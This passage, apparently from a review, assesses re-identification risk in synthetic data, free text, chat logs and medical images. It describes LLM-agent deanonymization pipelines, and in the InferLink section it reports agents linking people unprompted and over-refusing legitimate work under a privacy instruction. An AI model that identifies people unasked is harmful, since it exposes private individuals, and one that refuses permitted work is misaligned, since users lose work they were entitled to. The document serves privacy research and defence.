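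*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes a related measure, the share of synthetic records that are closer to a training record than to a held-out one. If the generator hasn't copied its training data, the share should be about 50%. The paper also warns against deleting synthetic records that exactly match real ones, because in a large enough synthetic dataset, a conspicuous gap would show that the missing record was in the training data.

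In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested whether data that pass the check are safe. They ran each of three older generators on each of three datasets, producing more than 10,000 synthetic tables. In seven of the nine combinations, every table passed the check and two similar ones. They then ran membership attacks on 100 unusual people in each combination, and the AUC was above 0.8 for some of them. In one combination they attacked all 1,000 people in the training data, and the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

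The most exposed person was the only one in a US census dataset whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". The country appeared in 92% of the generator's synthetic tables when it had trained on that person's record, and in none when it hadn't. Anyone who saw the country in a synthetic table could therefore tell that this person was in the training data.

DCR did not detect this because it weights every column equally. A synthetic record with the rare country but a different age, job and education is far from the real one, so the synthetic records with that country were not the closest to the person's own record here.

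The average distance was no better as a guide to risk, since tables further from the training data were not reliably harder to attack. Yao and colleagues found the same with newer *diffusion* generators, which turn random noise into records step by step. All 20 tables passed the check, but for most of them, an attacker with full access to the generator could identify more than 20% of the members tested without wrongly flagging any of 200 non-members. This is a clear leak, although a test with 200 non-members can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1%.

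Against the older generators, these attackers trained 1,000 models for each target on similar data. That makes the attack better suited to an audit than to a casual attacker, but DCR is also meant to be an audit. DCR can catch a generator that mostly copies its training data, so failing the check is a useful warning, but passing it is weak evidence of privacy. Developers still rely on it. For example, *LLM-TabLogic* (2025) presents a new generator and measures its privacy with a version of DCR.

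### Anonymeter's scores

Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, introduced Anonymeter, free software that attacks a synthetic dataset once for each of the EU's three legal tests:

- **Singling out:** the attacker finds a combination of values that only one synthetic record has, and guesses that exactly one real person has it too.
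- **Linkability:** the attacker has two files with different columns about the same people. For each half of a person's data, the attacker finds the most similar synthetic record. If both halves lead to the same one, the attacker links them.
- **Inference:** the attacker finds the synthetic record most similar to what is known about a person and copies the hidden value from it.

The software runs each attack on people in the training data and on a control group that the generator never saw. Success on the control group can come only from general patterns, so the score counts what is left:

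risk = (success on training records − success on control records) / (1 − success on control records)

Suppose a clinic releases synthetic data, and an attacker uses them to guess diagnoses. The guesses are right for 1,400 of 2,000 patients in the training data (70%) and for 1,200 of 2,000 in the control group (60%). The risk is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25, because the attack beat the control result by 10 points and a perfect attack would have beaten it by 40. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.06. A 10-point gap between 90% and 80% would give a risk of 0.5, because a perfect attack could beat that control result by only 20 points.

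Anonymeter also compares each attack with random guessing and warns the user to discard any attack that does no better, because a badly designed attack could make a dataset look safe.

To test the scores, Giomi and colleagues mixed known shares of real training records into a dataset. The scores were near zero when it contained none and generally rose in step with the share. The linkability score was an exception, staying at or below 20% on one census dataset even when a large share of the records came from the training data.

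That weakens one of their conclusions. Linkability scored low on all three of their synthetic datasets, which they took as support for the idea that synthetic data break the links between records and people. On the census dataset, the low score may only mean that the attack was poor at finding links.

Anonymeter picks its targets at random, so its scores are averages. Giomi and colleagues prefer this to Stadler's approach of testing a few hand-picked outliers, which gives little information about the risk across a whole dataset. But an average can hide a high risk to someone like the person from the Netherlands. If the clinic's data completely exposed two of the 2,000 patients and nobody else, the risk score would be at most 0.0025. A publisher therefore needs to test both random targets and outliers. *FEST* (2025), a later evaluation framework, combines Anonymeter's three attacks with distance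 measures, but this does not fill the gap.

### Links through behaviour

Both synthetic and coarsened tables may preserve habits that identify people. Two customers may share an age band and region, for example, while only one of them opens every marketing email before dawn. Khvatov and Neyman (2026), in *CVPL*, propose a way to measure this risk by comparing the original table with the protected one:

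1. Group the records by broad quasi-identifiers, such as age band and region.
2. Turn each record's quasi-identifiers and behaviour into numbers, then condense them into a few that capture the strongest patterns.
3. Compare each original record with the protected records in its group. Count it as linkable if at least one is similar enough.

The method was tested on 10,000 simulated records of customers' contacts with marketing, under 19 protection settings. Some tables that satisfied k-anonymity still had many linkable records. Behaviour outside the usual quasi-identifiers accounted for 60.4% of the risk the method detected.

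The percentage comes from invented customers, so it can't be applied to real ones. The Netflix attack is better evidence that behaviour can identify people, because its records were real. CVPL adds a way for a publisher to see which columns make the links possible.

A record also counts as "linkable" even if the similar one belongs to somebody else. In one comparison, CVPL flagged 26% of records, and its best match was right 34% of the time. The older Fellegi–Sunter method flagged 93% and was right 13% of the time. Khvatov and Neyman treat this as a weakness of the older method, which is reasonable if false matches are the main concern. But if those precision figures apply to the flagged records, Fellegi–Sunter correctly linked about 12% of all records and CVPL about 9%.

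Khvatov and Neyman describe their estimate as an upper bound because they assume the attacker holds the entire original table. The bound covers attackers who use the same method with poorer data, but an attacker with a better way of comparing records could find links that CVPL misses.

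## Linking free text, chat logs and medical images

Search queries, forum posts and doctors' letters have no fixed columns for an attacker to join, so for a long time someone had to read them to link them to a person. The *New York Times* reporters Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller did this in 2006 with the pseudonymised search logs that AOL published. They followed user 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in one subdivision of the same county. These searches led them to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed the searches were hers.

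She had also searched for hand tremors, nicotine and bipolar disorder. Anyone reading the log might have concluded that she was ill, but she told the reporters that she often looked up conditions for friends. A correct match can therefore still lead to false beliefs about the person. AOL withdrew the file within days, but other people had already copied it.

### From posts to personal traits

A program can easily check whether two tables both contain "Harbour", but it is much harder to write one that recognises what a passing remark reveals. Suppose someone complains online about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn". A reader who knows that drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne can infer where the writer lives. The Netflix algorithm could not use this remark, because it compares entries in matching columns. Language models can make the inference because they have learned such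 facts from their training text.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) used the hook-turn remark as an example and tested nine language models on 520 real Reddit profiles. The models read each person's comments and guessed up to eight traits, including age, occupation, income and location. The best accuracy was about 85% on the first guess and 95% within three guesses. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human profilers and took 1/240 of the time.

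"Correct" here means that the model agreed with the researchers, who had labelled the profiles by reading the same comments. The researchers could also see which forum each comment came from and look up difficult clues on the web. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can replace a human profiler, but weaker evidence that either is right about the person. About a quarter of the labels were for sex, which anyone can guess correctly about half the time by chance. Even after standard software had removed personal details, models could still infer location and age from regional slang and context.

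Traits inferred from a person's writing narrow the search for their identity. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system that inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user. The researchers then took the ten most identifiable users and used LinkedIn's search filters to see how few people matched their attributes.

### Matching accounts to people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated the step of identifying people from their traits. They began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles. The researchers then gave the summary to an *agent*, a language model that can search the web and choose its next search. The agent named 226 of the 338 users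 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and nearly always abstained on the rest. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was therefore 90%. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

An agent's web searches are hard to study, so the researchers also built an attack with a fixed pool of candidates and four stages:

1. **Extract:** a language model turns a user's posts into a short list of facts, such as job, city and interests.
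2. **Search:** the program converts each list into an embedding and finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest.
3. **Reason:** a language model compares the closest candidates in detail and picks one or none.
4. **Calibrate:** the program scores its confidence in each match, so that the attacker can ignore the doubtful ones.

To check the matches, the researchers needed people whose accounts they could already connect. Some had linked their own accounts, and the researchers hid the link. For others, they split one Reddit account in two, by forum or by date, and tested whether the attack could reunite the halves. This is how many people the attack found at 99% precision, compared with an adaptation of the Netflix algorithm:

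| Task | Candidates | Older method | Four-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match users of a general film forum to users of specialist ones | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match Reddit users' older and newer comments | 10,000 | near 0% | about a third |

In the LinkedIn test, the older method had only a table of 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages. Much of the gap therefore reflects the information the language model could extract from the text. The film-forum comparison is more like-for-like because both methods used film titles, dates and ratings estimated from the comments, although the language model could also read the full text when it checked a match. Nearly half of the film-forum users had only one film in common between the two places. At 90% precision, the attack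 found 3.1% of those users but 48.1% of users with ten or more films in common.

A few confident mistakes could also change the 45.1% recall considerably, because it represents about 445 correct matches among 987 targets, and 99% precision allows only four or five wrong ones. In the experiment on pool size, recall at the same precision was 33.0% with the full pool.

### Larger pools, missing targets and careful users

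Enlarging the Hacker News pool from 1,000 candidates to 89,000 reduced recall at 90% precision from 68.3% to 55.2%. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 100 million candidates and predicted a recall of about 27%. That is more than a thousand times as many candidates as they tested, and forecasts from the 2025 scaling law were typically off by more than 20 points over that range.

They also estimated a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 has a match, but their test was too small to support this. Among a million such targets, 100 would have a match and the attack would find nine. To keep precision at 90%, it could give a wrong name to only one of the million. The researchers tested about 5,000 people without a match. Even if the attack named none of them, its true error rate could be as high as 0.06% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about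 600 wrong names for every nine right ones.

People who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for this reason, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for other users. Even then, precision would fall because a smaller share of the guesses would be correct. If the web-searching agent had correctly identified a quarter as many Hacker News users and made the same 25 mistakes, its precision would have been 69% instead of 90%.

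### The Netflix and AOL data again

Ko and colleagues tested whether agents could repeat the classic attacks without a specially designed algorithm. For the Netflix data, they drew three pools of 1,000 subscribers. They took a few ratings from a subscriber's record, changed about half of them by one star and moved the dates by up to 21 days. The agent had to match these altered ratings to the original record, with only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates.

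| Ratings known | Original algorithm | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The paper's headline comparison for two ratings is 79.2% for GPT-5 against 56.0% for the algorithm. That version of the algorithm accepted dates only within 14 days, although about a third of the altered dates were off by more. Allowing 21 days raised its result to 60.2%, which is the fairer figure. GPT-5 was still clearly better, apparently because it made more use of weak clues to choose between similar records. Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved, and its results with two ratings varied widely between the three pools.

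The experiment shows that an attacker no longer has to work out a scoring formula. It didn't test whether an agent could search the full release of 480,189 subscribers, because the pools were tiny by comparison and always included the target.

For the AOL data, the researchers chose 40 long search histories in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred. They first removed histories in which people had identified themselves, for example by searching for their own name. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers accepted ten after checking them against public records. In one case, the agent combined searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and particular venues until only one person fitted.

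The researchers picked histories that looked promising, so ten out of 40 is not a success rate for AOL users in general. They also did not ask the ten people whether the matches were right, whereas the reporters had asked Thelma Arnold. But the reporters' case was famous partly because it took skill and patience, and an agent can now do much of that work.

### Linkage during ordinary tasks

An agent may also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called *InferLink* to measure this. Each test contains two invented tables of ten people. One table is anonymised, and exactly one person appears in both. In one example, a shop has a table of customers' purchases and a table of anonymous reviews. The user may ask a business question, such as whether people who write reviews spend more, or may ask the agent to find a particular customer among the reviewers.

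The researchers then repeated the tests with an added instruction to protect privacy. The table shows how often each model linked the right person and how well it completed the task, scored from 0 to 1.

| Request | Model | Linked, before → after | Task score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
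| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find a given person | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| Find a given person | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Find a given person | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

The benchmark's design partly encourages this behaviour, because the researchers discarded any task that an agent could solve with one table. It is therefore natural for an agent to compare the two tables and notice who appears in both. But with the privacy instruction, Claude 4.5 linked far fewer people and completed the ordinary tasks almost as well, so most of the linking was unnecessary.

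Ko and colleagues describe the drop from 0.99 to 0.45 as excessive refusal. Some refusal is reasonable there, since the user has asked for what the instruction forbids. GPT-5's results suggest a model can do most of the legitimate work without making the link.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On 4 December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists in the dataset to describe a recent project, and a detailed description can be enough to find the published paper.

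Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to discuss published work. An agent with web search linked six of the scientists to specific publications, for less than 50 cents and in about four minutes per interview. Li checked each match by comparing the methods, timeline and team in the interview with those in the publication. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author. A paper with several authors would only narrow the interviewee down to a team, so the six matches do not necessarily identify six people.

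Lermen and colleagues repeated the attack on 33 scientists. Their agent named 11, of which they rejected two that contradicted something in the interview and judged the other nine correct. Ko and colleagues also accepted six matches. Each team withheld the names to protect the participants, so outsiders cannot tell whether the teams found the same people. All three teams relied on their own reading of the evidence. A careful reader can reject a poor match but may be unable to tell apart two members of the same laboratory.

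In October 2026, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, using newer models. A first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of them pointed to Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. Wen and Li repeated the promising searches and generally kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. That left 43 people, or 3.4% of the participants. Repeating the searches removes random errors, but a model may make the same mistake every time.

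Li had reported the first results to Anthropic a day after the release and suggested taking the data down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, it had clarified the dataset's description but taken no further action.

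Li objects that the interviewer had assured participants in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Some scientists had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break an employer's or journal's rules. Consent to publication gives little protection to people who can't foresee what will identify them. A scientist knows not to mention a name or a university, but may not realise that describing an unusual method is just as revealing.

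### Testing defences on invented interviews

Nobody can check the real interviews properly, so Wen and Li generated 822 artificial ones. Each used public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit and linked to a page about themselves. The five best set-ups, each a model with web search, identified 47–48% of these people. The stronger models' high-confidence identifications were correct about 89–97% of the time.

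The rate is far higher than the 3.4% for the real interviews, probably because everyone in the artificial set had a public presence. Many were journalists, film-makers or company founders. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest, since many actors share the same film credits. The main value of the artificial interviews is that researchers can use them to compare defences. Wen and Li did this with 143 interviews that at least one model had already identified:

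| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Mask names, places and organisations | 62% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the text | 46% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34% |
| Instruct the model not to identify anyone | 22% |

Developers usually mask names before publishing chat logs. Masking did little to prevent identification here, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. A job, a project and a date can identify someone without a name. False details worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person. False details also make the interview less useful for research.

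The instruction had the lowest average, but it protects people only when someone chooses to include it, and an attacker can leave it out. Even with the instruction, in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already found the name in its searches.

### Recognising a writer from memory

Without web access, three models with publicly available weights named 15–28% of the people in Wen and Li's artificial interviews. In these cases, the auxiliary data are what the model learned about the person during training.

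In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time and asked who had written it, with no web search and no list of candidates. It named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or who wrote them, so the model could not have memorised the answers. On recent Reddit comments, it named the right account 31% of the time.

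Accuracy depended on how much of the person's writing the model had probably been trained on. It correctly attributed 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, but 2% of comments by people with no earlier posts there. The conference reviewers were machine-learning researchers, many of whom have written a lot in public, so the 55% figure doesn't apply to most people. A Reddit username is not a legal name, but it connects a new comment to everything else posted from that account.

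Models appear to identify authors partly from a text's topic and citations, not just its writing style. In a test on 34 recent papers, researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to suggest people who worked on each paper's topic. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When asked who wrote the full text, it answered correctly for 76%. Among 1,559 published journal reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer 80% of the time if the review cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the time if it didn't.

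The average also understates the risk to people the model can identify reliably. On the already public texts, 87% of Fable 5.2's answers with a reported confidence of at least 25% were correct. An attacker could act on those answers and ignore the others. Rewriting a text with another model gave some protection, reducing Opus 5.5's accuracy from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on a set of private peer reviews. Deleting old posts doesn't help against models already trained on them.

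### Chat logs

People often tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, because it asks follow-up questions. Ko and colleagues examined 1,916 anonymised ChatGPT sessions and selected 30 that contained personal clues. After they masked names, email addresses and file paths, an agent identified one person by combining details from several conversations, including a place, a role, a research topic and the timing of events. The logs came from at most 12 people connected to the researchers, who could confirm that the answer was right. One success shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

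Li cites earlier research that matched ChatGPT logs to published news articles containing text the chatbot had written. Here the article is the auxiliary data, and its byline may give the user's name.

Some services forward prompts to a chatbot without telling its provider who sent them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could still recognise users by comparing embeddings of new conversations with embeddings of old ones. The attack linked at least one anonymous conversation to the right user for about 50–75% of people in a set of coding sessions, but for at most about 10% in a set of general conversations.

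At these settings, the attack also wrongly matched 10% of users whose earlier conversations were not in the provider's records. That error rate is too high for a provider to safely accuse someone, but advertisers tolerate many mistakes. Counting a person as identified after one successful match favours the attacker when people have many conversations, because each conversation is another chance to match them.

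### Clinical letters

In *De-Anonymization of Health Data*, Aguelal and Palmieri found only 17 studies published since 2010 that had measured attacks on health data in practice. These studies covered genomes, medical records, brain scans, heart recordings and wearable devices. Doctors' letters are harder to protect than tables, because a name can appear anywhere in the text.

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, tested 15 programs that detect names and other identifiers. They recommend combining 13 of them and replacing everything that any one of them flags. On 400 German hospital discharge letters, the combination missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but it also flagged about 13% of the words that were not identifiers.

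In October, Maier (2026), in an article also called *The Text Beside the Image*, concluded that pseudonymising clinical text in this way had become "very safe". The evidence for near-perfect detection of names is strong, but the evidence about linkage comes mostly from a collection of emails. The attacker there tried to work out whom a message mentioned by comparing the surrounding words with those in other messages:

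| Documents | Right person ranked first, original text | After replacement | After replacement, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 72.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| Discharge letters | 2.7% | 0% | 0.7% |

The letters were hard to link even before the researchers protected them, because more than half of the patients appeared in only one letter and discharge letters all use similar language. The researchers had also inserted invented names into already de-identified letters and deliberately left the dates in. They did not test an attacker who knows when and why a neighbour was in hospital, which is the information Sweeney took from newspaper stories in Washington State. "Very safe" is therefore too strong a description of the letters as a whole.

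Maier and colleagues found that missed names caused most of the leaks in the emails. When they replaced a word only if two programs both flagged it, the number of names left in the text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the attacker's success rate rose from 0.9% to 5.1%.

The text that replaces a name can also affect how easily the person is identified. In a test on published court judgments, a language model had to pick the right person from ten names. It succeeded 99.5% of the time with the original text, 34% with a neutral label in place of each name, and 11% with realistic false names, barely above the 10% expected by chance. The researchers think the model remembered some of the cases and that the false names misled it. An attacker who knows the method can remove the extra protection by replacing the false names with neutral labels.

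### X-rays and brain scans

A medical image may identify a patient even when the file contains no text. Packhäuser and colleagues, cited by Maier and colleagues, re-identified patients from chest X-rays without names. The attack matches X-rays of the same person, so it can put a name to an unnamed X-ray only if the attacker also has a named one of that patient.

An MRI scan of the whole head includes the surface of the face, which software can reconstruct and compare with ordinary photographs of named people online. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) cite a test on 182 people in which free software picked the right photograph up to 59% of the time and commercial software 92–98% of the time. Every participant's photograph was in the pool, which made the task easier than searching the internet.

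Removing the face from the scan makes matching much harder. In another cited study, the right match came first 9.6% of the time among 157 candidates, 0.8% among 6,500 and 0.03% among 865,000. The last rate is still about 260 times better than chance, but too low for an attacker to rely on.

The brain itself is also distinctive. A map of which regions are active together, for example, can show that two anonymous scans came from the same person. Pernet and colleagues therefore asked brain-imaging specialists to rate 34 types of data separately for singling out and for re-identification. The specialists then settled disagreements in small groups:

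| Class | Types of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | 1 | Unaltered structural MRI or CT scan of the head |
| Distinctive | 20 | Scan with the face removed, or map of connections in one brain |
| Low likelihood | 13 | Average map for a group |

Pernet and colleagues conclude that, considering the images alone, 38–67% of these types could be shared with minimal restrictions. The lower figure covers the low-likelihood class, and the higher one adds ten borderline types from the distinctive class.

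These ratings are expert opinions, not measured success rates, and only four to seven people took part in each of the final discussions. They also leave out patients with visible abnormalities, as well as the age, sex and clinical details that researchers usually publish with a scan. An attacker might identify someone from those details alone.

The specialists rated most of the data as low-risk mainly because the public has no large collection of named brain scans to match against. This lowers the risk from strangers, but it offers little protection against someone with access to a hospital's own named scans of the same patients.
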